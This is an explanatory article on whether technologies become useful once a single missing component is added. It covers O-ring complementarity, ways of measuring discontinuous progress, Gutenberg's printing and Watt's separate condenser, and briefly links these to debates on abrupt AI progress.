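# Technologies said to have been completed by one missing component, from the printing press to AI

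## The claim that one missing part can make a technology work

Popular accounts of invention often describe many people spending years on components that amount to nothing until a single part turns them into a working machine. In the usual telling, flying machines had wings and engines before 1903 but lacked a way for the pilot to keep control, which the Wright brothers supplied; electric lamps had glass bulbs and generators but lacked a filament that would last, which Edison supplied. The missing-piece claim, the general form of these stories, is that a system's other parts already existed and adding one more made it work. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to advance abruptly cite such inventions as precedents. How relevant the precedents are depends on what the claim means and how one measures an abrupt gain.

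### Ten parts, nine of them in hand

A device that needs ten parts doesn't work with two of them, or five, or nine. It works only once the tenth is added. A graph of parts collected would rise in even steps, while a graph of performance would stay at zero and then jump. Someone who saw only the performance graph couldn't tell a project with nine parts from one with two. In the strongest form of the claim, the steady work of assembling parts therefore gives an outside observer no warning of the result.

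Parts like these are complementary: they are worth little alone because each needs the others. The economist Michael Kremer gave the idea a mathematical form. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product, and took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. He gave each worker a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. The qualities multiply. Kremer wrote about workers and firms, but the same arithmetic fits a machine:

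value of the device = q1 × q2 × … × q10 (as a share of its maximum)

If a device's performance is the product of the quality of its ten parts, each rated from 0 to 1, then nine perfect parts and a tenth of quality 0 give a performance of 0. Raising the tenth to 1 raises performance to 1. If the other nine are only decent, at 0.9 each, a perfect tenth part raises performance from 0 to about 0.39. If they are poor, at 0.5 each, it raises performance to only about 0.002, and the device would still appear not to work. The other nine parts must therefore already be good, which is harder to establish for a machine from a century ago than that they existed. The formula also explains why inventors crowd around a nearly complete device, since improving one part is worth more when the others are better. Kremer used that property to show why firms with skilled workers in every other post bid the most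 for a skilled worker in the last one.

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) gives the idea some empirical support by counting how many recipes a cook can make as a kitchen fills up. With all 381 ingredients, the cook can make 56,498 recipes. With a third of the ingredients, the cook can make 597, about 1 percent. The chance that the smaller kitchen has everything a recipe needs is one in three for a recipe with one ingredient, one in nine for two, and about one in 59,000 for ten. Ingredients that belong to complicated recipes therefore seem useless early and become useful later. Cayenne appears in 7,950 of the recipes and cocoa in only 4,801, but cocoa is more useful in the small kitchen, where it appears in roughly 86 workable recipes and cayenne in 40. The researchers found more of these reversals among the development tools used in software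 products than among ingredients, and hardly any among the letters in English words.

These results support the claim only in part. A component can become much more useful after years of seeming idle. But cayenne became useful because the kitchen gained many other ingredients, not because of any single purchase. Across a whole cookbook, the rise is also smooth, though steep. By the formula of Fink and colleagues, doubling the number of ingredients in the kitchen multiplies the number of ten-ingredient recipes that use cayenne by about 2 to the ninth power, or 512. Only an individual recipe goes from impossible to possible when one ingredient is added. A technology that serves many purposes, each with its own list of necessary parts, should behave more like the cookbook. The study also took the list of possible recipes as given and counted every recipe equally, whereas an inventor has no such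 list and can't assume that all inventions are equally valuable.

### Why the last part gets the credit

If a device needs all ten of its parts, removing any one of them stops it. The claim that the tenth part made it work is therefore true, but it is equally true of the other nine. The tenth differs only in that it came last, and if the parts had arrived in the reverse order, whoever found part one would have received the credit. Identifying the last part explains why the device began working when it did, but it is a poor guide to where the difficulty lay or which part took the most work.

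People often treat the last of several necessary steps as the only cause. In *The good, the bad, and the timely* (2014), Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues gave online volunteers a story about two employees, Alice and Zoe, who log in to the same company computer. Nobody knows that the computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once. When the two logged in at the same moment, 81.5 percent of respondents said that both had caused the email. When one logged in after the other, only 42.5 percent in one version and 36.4 percent in the other said so, while 40.0 and 47.7 percent, respectively, named only the later arrival, although both women had done the same thing and the email needed both of them. The story is far removed from the history of engineering, and many respondents still credited both women. The preference for the later arrival also almost vanished when the earlier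 one had broken a company rule and the later one had not, although the rule had no bearing on the email. Respondents seem to pick out whatever strikes them as notable, which in the story of an invention is usually the last step.

A second difficulty is that the list of parts is drawn up in hindsight. A historian can say that nine parts existed and one was missing, but the inventor did not know there would be ten. A machine that fails to run could be missing one part or five. The count also depends on how the historian divides up the machine. An engine can be treated as one part or as two hundred, and a single part was missing only if the engine counts as one. Anyone testing a missing-piece claim therefore has to ask what state the other parts were in and who was still improving them.

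The missing part may also not be strictly necessary, because people can do its job before it exists. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, makes this point in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities). Cars will not suddenly get better at finding their way when they can drive themselves, since human drivers already navigate by computer. In terms of the ten parts, a person does the tenth job at a quality of perhaps 0.6, so the device is useful early and the proper tenth part brings a modest improvement. People cannot always fill the gap, however. AI Impacts concedes that a human driver cannot make use of the fast reactions of a computer that steers badly.

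### Three dates

Even when the last part does complete a device, "it suddenly worked" can refer to any of three events, which may be decades apart.

The first demonstration is the date when someone first shows the complete device working at all. The performance jump is the date when a measured quantity, such as distance flown or work per bushel of coal, rises well above its earlier trend. The date of large economic value is when the technology becomes worth a great deal to users and producers, as shown by sales, adoption, cost savings or output. A claim about one of these dates is not evidence about the others.

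Every device goes at some moment from not working to working, so an abrupt first demonstration is weak evidence of anything else. AI Impacts leaves such events out of its study of jumps for this reason. The first Xootr scooter, for example, was an infinitely large jump in the number of Xootr scooters, measured in years of past progress, but it did not change anyone's journey to work much. The first aeroplane was a jump from zero in the number of powered flights, but it did not go far, fast or high, and it was slower than the train. Broad measures, such as the speed at which passengers can travel, are the better test, because a new device that matters should change some quantity that people already cared about and already pursued by other means.

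Performance can also jump while value for money barely improves. AI Impacts argues that this should be the usual pattern, using the example of a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second, when guns now reach 100. Makers who knew this would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun, so buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, and value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a large jump in explosive power per unit of mass but, on AI Impacts' reading, not obviously one in cost-effectiveness. The group calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument appears to assume that makers know where the threshold is, which is questioned in the notes to *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the debate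 over abrupt AI progress. If nobody knows, nobody spends in advance to reach the threshold, and whoever passes it by chance gets the whole gain cheaply.

Adoption can also jump while performance improves only gradually. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* applies Kremer's model, in which the qualities of tasks multiply together, to firms that replace workers with machines. Automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the next, so as machines improve, the firm may do best to wait and then automate several tasks together.

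The choice of quantity also matters for any single date. For the cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several measures, including cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day by actual users, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of gins in use. A new design could greatly increase the laboratory figure almost immediately, but the number of gins in use could rise only as fast as workshops built them and growers bought them.

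### The size of a jump

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden jumps in technological trends, AI Impacts devised a unit for comparing how abruptly technologies as different as aeroplanes and steam engines advanced. The unit is the number of years of ordinary progress that arrived at once, and a discontinuity is a performance jump measured in that unit.

size of the jump in years = (new value − value the old trend predicted) ÷ old yearly gain

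Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 100 at the last record. Five years later the trend predicts 110, but a new device reaches 140. Dividing the 30-unit gap by 2 gives a jump of 15 years of progress. A worked example from AI Impacts also uses a trend of 2 units a year, with a last record of 600 and a new value of 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, and subtracting the 5 years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The formula above gives the same answer, since the trend predicted 610 and 190 divided by 2 is 95.

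Many technologies improve by a steady percentage, so that the yearly gain in units keeps growing. There one does the same sum in logarithms:

size of the jump in years = (log of new value − log of predicted value) ÷ log of (1 + yearly growth rate)

The logarithms can use any base, as long as it is the same throughout. A device that doubles the predicted value represents about 7 years of progress if the quantity had been growing by 10 percent a year, and 35 years if it had been growing by 2 percent. A large number of years can therefore mean a great advance, or a modest advance in something that had barely been improving, so it helps to know the raw gain too.

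The size of a jump depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend, which is a matter of judgement. Suppose the quantity in the 600-to-800 example had taken fifty years to climb from 500 to 600. Assuming a straight line gives the jump of 95 years, while assuming steady percentage growth gives about 74. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, leans towards exponential in doubtful cases, and uses the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch it has chosen. It counts a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred as large. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, rather than from a line through sparse or noisy data. AI Impacts puts the 2007 jump in computer chess ratings at a little over five years, which is small on this scale.

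The method handles long stalls poorly, and missing-piece stories describe long stalls. Suppose a quantity rises steadily, stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in one step. If the trend is based on the years before the stall, the jump is zero, because the quantity has only returned to that trend. If the trend is based on the stall itself, the yearly gain is close to zero and almost any improvement counts as an enormous jump. If the gain is exactly zero, the formula fails, as it did for the scooter. A figure for a "stuck" technology therefore means little unless the reader knows which years the trend covers.

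### Why AI researchers care

If present AI systems resemble the device with nine parts, and lack one ability that their other abilities depend on, then gaining that ability might bring very large improvements with little warning. The last step need not be a great discovery. *Missing gear for intelligence* describes an AI that is no help in AI research until a slight improvement lets it automate some of the work, and the first project to get that far pulls ahead of the others. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects abrupt change, argued that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. The multiplying qualities also support the opposite view. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes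 that economic growth will not speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. On his account, several parts are missing, and supplying one of them is not enough to make the device work.

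## Gutenberg's printing press from the 1450s

Johannes Gutenberg, a craftsman from Mainz in Germany, printed a Latin Bible in the early 1450s with movable metal type, separate letters that a printer arranges into a page, prints from, and then rearranges for the next page. The press was one of the few parts he could take over almost ready-made, although popular histories credit him with inventing it. His workshop contributed a way to produce large numbers of uniform metal letters and an ink that would stick to them.

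### What already existed

Paper reached Europe centuries before Gutenberg's press. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, lists paper mills in Islamic Spain and Sicily in the tenth century, at 20 places in Catalonia and Italy by 1300, and in German towns such as Nuremberg, Cologne and Frankfurt between 1390 and 1450. People had used screw presses to squeeze grapes for centuries. Goldsmiths and coin makers knew how to cut a design into a hard metal punch and strike the punch into softer metal, and other trades cast small objects in moulds. European printers were already making pictures and short texts from woodblocks, which a carver made by cutting away everything except the lines that should print.

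Chinese printers had used woodblocks for centuries when Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Around 1300 the official Wang Zhen described a set of wooden type, and Korean printers were casting metal type by 1377, the date of the oldest surviving book printed with it. Historians have found no firm evidence that Gutenberg knew of any of this.

### From punch to page

In the traditional account of Gutenberg's method, a worker cut a raised mirror image of a letter on the end of a steel rod, called a punch. The worker then hammered the punch into a small piece of copper to make a matrix, which held the sunken shape of the letter. The matrix fitted into a hand mould, whose two halves slid together or apart to suit a narrow "i" or a wide "m" while keeping every other dimension constant. A caster poured in molten metal, let it set, then opened the mould and took out one piece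 of type. One matrix could produce thousands of copies of a letter, all the same height, so a whole page of type touched the paper evenly.

The metal had to melt easily, fill the mould without bubbles, keep its shape as it cooled and survive repeated pressing. According to Dittmar, a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony met these demands, and printers kept the recipe secret. The water-based inks used on woodblocks would have slid off metal, so Gutenberg made his from oil and soot (Quillette, *From Incunables to iPhones*, 2023). Printers laid paper over the inked type and squeezed the two together in a press adapted from the winepress. Pressing let Gutenberg print on both sides of the sheet, whereas woodblock printers usually rubbed the back by hand, which spoiled it for a second text.

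### Several parts were missing

Writers who pick out one decisive part usually choose the casting of type. Dittmar calls it the key innovation, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* singles out the hand mould. But when Gutenberg began, Europe had no hand mould for type, no proven type metal and no suitable ink, so at least three parts were missing. These parts were complementary, since uniform metal letters are of little use with an ink that runs off them. Dittmar applies Kremer's O-ring model to the trade and says a printer needed movable type, an oily ink, skill in inking and presswork, and an unusual mixture of mechanical and intellectual ability. Printers developed the ink and the presswork specifically for printing, so neither was already available.

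The work also took a long time. Gutenberg was already experimenting in Strasbourg in the late 1430s. When a business partner there died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take apart a press and destroy evidence of their collaboration, according to trial documents that Dittmar cites. The Bible came some fifteen years later. Others in Avignon and Haarlem were trying to develop printing at the time.

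It isn't certain that the first printed books were made by the process described above. If a workshop cast every "a" from one matrix, all its printed "a"s should look alike, apart from accidents of ink and paper. The computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the Princeton librarian Paul Needham tested this on early printing from Mainz, in research that Agüera y Arcas presented in a talk titled *Computational History In Action*. In a related 2001 paper, Agüera y Arcas and Adrienne Fairhall compared the letters in a papal bull that Gutenberg printed in 1456. Dittmar reports that they found hundreds of different versions of each letter. Agüera y Arcas and Needham proposed that the workshop cast its type in temporary moulds, perhaps of sand, remade for each casting. On that view, Gutenberg could cast only a few letters at a time, and the permanent metal matrix came later, possibly from other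 printers.

Letter shapes also vary for other reasons. Ink spreads unevenly, damp paper shrinks as it dries, type wears, and workers may have filed pieces by hand. A workshop could also have used several matrices for the same letter. Specialists disagree about how much of the variation these causes explain. The dispute matters for the missing-piece claim because, if Agüera y Arcas and Needham are right, the component usually given the credit was absent from the first demonstration. It would belong instead to the later period when printing became cheap and spread across Europe.

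### Why East Asian type had a smaller effect

Korean printers had metal type at least seventy years before Gutenberg, but publishing did not expand there as it did in Europe. China printed on a large scale, but mostly from woodblocks and with fewer titles. According to Quillette, Europe produced at least 3,500 editions a year during the sixteenth century, while Ming China produced fewer than 50 a year. These figures understate Chinese printing because Chinese publishers issued many copies of each title.

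One explanation is the writing system. A European printer could set any text with a few hundred different characters, so a method for making thousands of copies of each one soon proved worthwhile. Chinese needs thousands of different characters, many of them rarely used in a given book, and Wang Zhen's set contained about 60,000 pieces. Korea is a partial test of this explanation, because it already had metal type when it acquired an alphabet in the 1440s. No printing boom followed, but Korean scholars and officials went on writing in Chinese characters, so printers had little chance to exploit the alphabet.

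Another explanation is that woodblocks had advantages over movable type. Carving a page took time, but the publisher could store the finished block and print a few more copies whenever buyers appeared. Printers with movable type had to break up each page to reuse the letters, so they had to guess the demand and pay for all the paper in advance. For a Chinese publisher who could hire carvers cheaply, movable type could be the worse technology, which would explain why printers who knew about it kept using blocks.

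Other accounts stress the market. The Korean court controlled much of the casting of type and printed small runs for officials, whereas in Europe, as Dittmar notes, printing fell outside the guild rules and anyone with the money could enter. This explanation fits Korea better than China, which had many commercial publishers. The absence of the press and oily ink is another explanation, though it is unclear whether Chinese printers lacked them or simply did not need them, since thin paper and a brush worked well with woodblocks. The economics of woodblocks seems the strongest explanation for China because it explains why printers chose blocks as well as what they lacked. All of these explanations imply that metal type was much more valuable in some settings than in others.

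### How Gutenberg lost his workshop

The first demonstration can be dated fairly firmly to October 1454, the date on a printed indulgence (a church document granting remission of punishment for sins). The Bible, in an edition of 158 or 180 copies, was complete or nearly so by then. Gutenberg lost his workshop despite this technical success. Johann Fust, a Mainz merchant, had lent him 800 guilders around 1450 and roughly the same again about two years later. In 1455 Fust sued for repayment with interest, won, and took over the workshop. He ran it with Peter Schöffer, formerly Gutenberg's chief workman and later Fust's son-in-law, while Gutenberg carried on printing elsewhere in Mainz on a smaller scale.

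The economics of the trade explain much of this. A printer paid for metal, paper and wages months or years before selling a finished book. Dittmar calculates that in the early 1500s, a complete set of equipment cost a printer who could not make his own type between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages, not including paper. Printers therefore usually needed a financial backer, and Gutenberg's could demand his money back.

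### More books, and cheaper ones

*Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. It bases its manuscript figures on surviving copies, corrected for losses and gaps in the record, and its print figures on the editions listed in library catalogues, multiplied by assumed print runs. *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, by the Wikipedia contributor Tentotwo (2011), reproduces these totals, which are rounded here.

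| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.8 million | none |
| 13th | 1.8 million | none |
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | no estimate | 217.4 million |

Scribes were already producing more each century, and their output nearly doubled in the fifteenth. Printers then produced two and a half times as many books in about fifty years as scribes had in a hundred, or about a quarter of a million a year against an average of 50,000 manuscripts. The printed totals depend heavily on the assumed size of an edition. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* cites an older figure of ten million items, at 250 copies per edition, and another of twenty million, which implies 500 copies per edition. Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books* gives 17 million. Even the lowest of these figures is twice the century's manuscript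 output.

AI Impacts tested the Buringh and Van Zanden series for discontinuities and found a jump in 1500 equal to 180 years of progress at the earlier rate, and another in 1550 equal to 138 years. The same test found jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, when no new machine was involved. Monasteries, universities and the growth of towns account for about 60 percent of the variation in medieval output. AI Impacts also warns that, because the series has only one observation per century before 1500, a jump of a hundred years might have been imperceptible from one year to the next. Its finding that output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards is firmer, but it too rests on fragile estimates of manuscript production.

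Book prices fell gradually. Dittmar estimates that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. On the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold reported that prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century, or 1.7 percent after adjusting for content and format. At 2.4 percent a year, prices would fall by about 70 percent in fifty years, which is consistent with the two-thirds estimate. Competition from an additional printing firm in a city lowered prices there by 25 percent. Evidence for the years after 1500 is less consistent. One Dutch series that Dittmar cites implies that real prices only halved over the next three centuries.

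The cost of copying a text fell much further. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato, while a scribe would have charged one florin for one copy. Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, calculates this as a 341-fold reduction in cost per book. Book prices fell far less, probably because paper, binding, unsold stock and the printer's profit did not shrink in proportion. A printed missal (the book of texts for the Mass) still cost two to four guilders unbound, when a journeyman earned about one guilder a month, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017). The performance jump is therefore a factor of 341 or a factor of three, depending on whether the measure is the charge for copying or the price of a book. AI Impacts could not determine whether there was a discontinuity in English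 prices, because it had only 32 price quotations from before 1450 and the fall after the press might continue an earlier one that began when paper replaced parchment.

### Economic effects on cities

Economic value is harder to trace, and Dittmar looked for it in the growth of cities. No one has income figures for most European towns of the period, so he used population instead, reasoning that towns grew mainly by attracting migrants and that prosperous towns attracted more of them. He compared the growth of 205 cities that had a press by 1500 with that of other cities, controlling for size, universities, political status, and access to rivers and the sea.

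Cities with a printing press had no clear growth advantage between 1400 and 1500, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew by about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without one. Printers might have picked towns that were about to flourish, so Dittmar made a second estimate using distance from Mainz. Most early printers had trained with Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices, and the first known printed instructions for casting type appeared only in 1540. Towns near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing, and Dittmar found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead.

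This method put the advantage at 78 percentage points, but his standard error implies a range from almost nothing to more than 200. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on. The gains also came mostly from ports. In the sample with continuous population data, the effect was small and statistically insignificant among cities that were not ports, and the very large effect among ports is estimated from 16 ports with presses. Dittmar's explanation is that printed arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals were most useful where long-distance trade was cheapest. Hundreds of these books appeared between 1480 and 1550.

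Economists who studied whole economies had found no evidence that printing raised productivity or income per head. Books were such a small part of spending that even a steep fall in their price saved consumers little, and one of these economists, Gregory Clark, called the overall effect "unmeasurably small". Dittmar argues that such calculations miss the wider benefits of cheap information. He estimates that printing accounted for 18 to 68 percent of European city growth from 1500 to 1600, assuming that presses did not draw people away from towns without them. He offers evidence for that assumption, but if it is wrong, part of the estimated gain was people moving between towns, which would barely show up in national totals.

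## Watt's separate condenser and the steam engine, 1765 to 1850

James Watt, unlike Gutenberg, began with a machine that already worked. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, had built a successful steam engine for pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Britain acquired more than 500 engines before Watt sold his first. In 1765 Watt devised a separate vessel for condensing the steam, which more than halved the coal that an ordinary engine burned for the same work. His case supports only a narrower missing-piece claim, that one part can make an existing machine much cheaper to run, although he is popularly remembered as the inventor of the steam engine.

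### A cylinder both hot and cold

Newcomen's engine had a large rocking beam with a pump rod hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The piston moved in an upright brass cylinder, open at the top and connected to a boiler. *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, a history by the economist Alessandro Nuvolari, describes the cycle. The weight of the pump rod pulled the piston up while steam, at about atmospheric pressure, filled the cylinder beneath it. A valve then shut off the boiler, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed into a small amount of water, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which lifted the pump rod. Fresh steam blew the water and air out of the cylinder, and the cycle began again.

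The cold spray cooled the cylinder as well as the steam. At the next stroke, much of the incoming steam condensed on the cold walls, reheating them without doing any work. Spraying less water kept the cylinder warmer but left some vapour in it, which weakened the vacuum and therefore the stroke. Operators found it cheapest to compromise, running the cylinder warm and using only part of the available air pressure.

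Watt saw a way out of this compromise while repairing a small Newcomen engine. The cylinder had to stay hot and the steam had to condense somewhere cold, and these requirements conflicted only because one vessel served both purposes. He added a second vessel, kept it cold, and used a pump to remove the air and water from it. When a valve opened between the two, steam rushed into the cold vessel, where the pressure was lower, and condensed there, so the cylinder stayed hot. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of cold air to push the piston down.

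Nuvolari places Watt's separate condenser in a longer sequence. In 1690 the French scientist Denis Papin described a single tube that served as boiler, cylinder and condenser. Newcomen made the boiler a separate vessel, and Watt did the same with the condenser.

### How large the saving was

Engineers compared engines by their duty, a measure Watt introduced. Duty is the number of pounds of water an engine can raise one foot per bushel of coal (about 94 pounds). In the table, the averages and the 1778 Cornish trial come from William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). The other figures come from *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank.

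| Engines | Date | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, average of 15 at Newcastle | 1769 | 5.6 |
| Newcomen, best | 1772 | 10 |
| Newcomen, two at a Cornish mine | 1778 | 7.0 |
| Watt, first sold | 1777 | 18 |
| Watt, best | 1792 | 26 |
| Watt, average of 17 in Cornwall | 1793 | 19.6 |
| High-pressure, Cornwall | 1814 | 55 |
| High-pressure, best in Cornwall | 1852 | 110 |

The engineer John Smeaton, who surveyed the Newcastle engines, later raised the duty of the Newcomen engine by 40 or 50 percent while keeping its basic design. He judged that Watt's engines had, on average, twice the duty of his own improved ones. Pole adds that Smeaton asked for permission to fit separate condensers to Newcomen engines to avoid rebuilding them completely.

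The number of years of earlier progress that Watt's improvement equalled depends on the assumed duty of the first engines. If the engine of 1712 matched the worst in Smeaton's survey, at 3.2 million, the best duty grew by 1.9 percent a year to reach 10 million in 1772. That trend predicts 11 million for 1777, and Watt's 18 million is about 26 years ahead of it. If the first engine matched the survey's average of 5.6 million, growth was only 1 percent a year and the jump is about 56 years. Straight-line trends from the same two starting points give 66 and 104 years. On AI Impacts' scale, all four jumps are substantial, and the 104-year jump is large.

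The jump almost disappears if the earlier trend is measured over a much shorter period. The best engine in Smeaton's survey had a duty of 7.4 million in 1769, and duty reached 10 million three years later, which is growth of about 10 percent a year. At that rate, Watt's first engines were only a year ahead of the trend. Three years is too short to establish a trend, and the two figures may describe engines in different districts, but they suggest that the Newcomen engine was improving quickly just before Watt overtook it.

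The high-pressure engine of 1814 was a larger single step than the condenser. It raised the best duty by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.8 for Watt's first engines. It was based on the work of the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick and used steam well above atmospheric pressure. Cornish engineers also closed the inlet valve early in the stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing as it expanded. Over the next 38 years they doubled the duty again through many smaller improvements, averaging about 1.8 percent a year.

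### Accurate cylinders, money and rotary motion

Watt's engine needed a cylinder accurate enough to hold steam without a water seal. Workshops in Newcomen's time could not bore a large cylinder accurately enough for the piston to fit tightly, so Newcomen sealed the gap with a leather disc and a layer of water on top. In Watt's engine, water leaking into the hot cylinder would have brought back the loss he was trying to remove. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster at Bersham in Wales, made the cylinder Watt needed with a machine whose cutting tool ran along a rigid bar supported at both ends. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) dates the first successful Watt engine to 1775, ten years after the idea. During that decade, the condenser was of little use without an accurate cylinder.

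The Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton supplied money and organisation. In 1769 he turned down an offer of rights to make the engine in three counties, telling Watt that it needed "money, very accurate workmanship and extensive correspondence". He wanted instead to build a factory to supply the whole world, and expected to make engines there 20 percent more cheaply. After the two became partners, they obtained a 1775 Act of Parliament extending Watt's 1769 patent until 1800. By May 1778 they were refusing orders for engines to be started before 1779, according to a history reproduced by the Hopkin Thomas Project.

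Until the late 1790s the partners earned most of their money from royalties. They set these in Cornwall by comparing each engine with the duty of 7.0 million measured on two old Newcomen engines in 1778. Pole reports that this standard later became a grievance because it left out Smeaton's improvements. Watt's first models did 2.6 times as much work per bushel as the old engines, but only 1.8 times as much as the best Newcomen engine.

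A pumping engine pulls in one direction and then pauses, but a cotton mill needs a steadily turning shaft. James Pickard patented the simplest solution, a crank with a flywheel, in 1780, so Watt designed a substitute, the sun-and-planet gear, in which one toothed wheel travels around another. *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to the Boulton and Watt archive, dates Watt's patent to 1781. In 1782 he introduced an engine in which steam pushed the piston in both directions, and in 1788 a governor, which kept the speed even. He switched to the crank when Pickard's patent expired in 1794. These changes opened a market in factories that the condenser alone could not have reached. Boulton and Watt also made horsepower a standard unit, so a mill owner could work out how large an engine to buy, at about 100 cotton spindles per horsepower.

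### Newcomen engines kept selling

John Kanefsky and John Robey published a list of the steam engines known to have been built in Britain up to 1800. Nuvolari and colleagues used an updated version, which lists 97 Newcomen engines up to 1733 and 442 from 1734 to 1774. Between 1775 and 1800, when buyers could choose between the two types, they bought 616 Newcomen engines and 479 Watt engines. The Newcomen totals include a few of Thomas Savery's older steam pumps, and another historian puts Watt's total at 449. The list records when each engine was built but not how long it ran.

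Coal prices explain much of the choice between Newcomen's engine and Watt's. Mines on a coalfield could burn coal of little value, so an engine that burned less saved them little money. Northumberland acquired 163 Newcomen engines over the eighteenth century and only 20 of Watt's. Cornwall, where coal for the copper and tin mines arrived by sea, acquired 75 Newcomen engines and 56 of Watt's, although Watt's were on sale for only the last quarter of the century. Across the 41 counties with recorded coal prices, each extra shilling per ton was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines between 1775 and 1800, but with no significant difference in the number of Watt engines.

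Local craftsmen could build and repair a Newcomen engine, and it could drive machinery by pumping water over a waterwheel. Wool mills in the West Riding of Yorkshire used this arrangement successfully. The condenser was therefore worth more where coal cost more, much as metal type was worth more with an alphabet than with thousands of characters.

### Little effect on growth before 1830

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated that steam contributed very little to British economic growth before 1830 (the details are in his 2003 working paper of the same title). He used growth accounting, which here adds two effects: the growth of steam power per worker, multiplied by the share of national income earned by steam engines, and the saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year,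 but engines earned only about 0.1 percent of national income, so the first effect added 0.004 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.005.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

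The figures are percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker. The largest effect came between 1850 and 1870, about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The first demonstration and the performance jump came within a few years of each other, long before the engine produced large economic value.

Steam power spread slowly because water power was a good alternative. In 1800, British industry had about 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power, and steam caught up only around 1830, when each supplied 160,000. The condenser also reduced the cost of power by less than it reduced coal use. Crafts puts the yearly cost of one horsepower at £33.5 for a Newcomen engine at a mine in 1760 and £20.4 for an engine in a Lancashire cotton mill in 1800, a fall of 39 percent. Coal use fell by 58 percent, from about 30 pounds to 12.5 pounds per horsepower each hour, but the engine cost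 more, at £56 per horsepower instead of £42. This is a modest version of the pattern AI Impacts expects, in which performance improves more than value for money.

Growth accounting could miss benefits that engines brought to other industries. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. He thinks they may have been much larger afterwards.

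The more efficient Cornish engine was also slow to spread. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, note that engineers outside Cornwall discussed its fuel savings at once, yet Watt's low-pressure design remained the preferred one in Lancashire. Crafts says that high-pressure engines made economic sense in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

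### Did Watt's patent delay progress?

In *James Watt*, Boldrin and Levine (2008) argue that the patent held steam power back, perhaps delaying the industrial revolution by a decade or two. They say that any better engine would have needed a separate condenser, and that Boulton and Watt used the courts to stop rivals from building one. Their main example is Jonathan Hornblower, who patented an engine in 1781 that used the steam in two cylinders, one after the other. He lost to Boulton and Watt in court in 1799 and had to pay royalties. Boldrin and Levine believe that other inventors, including Trevithick, waited for the patent to expire. They calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it expired.

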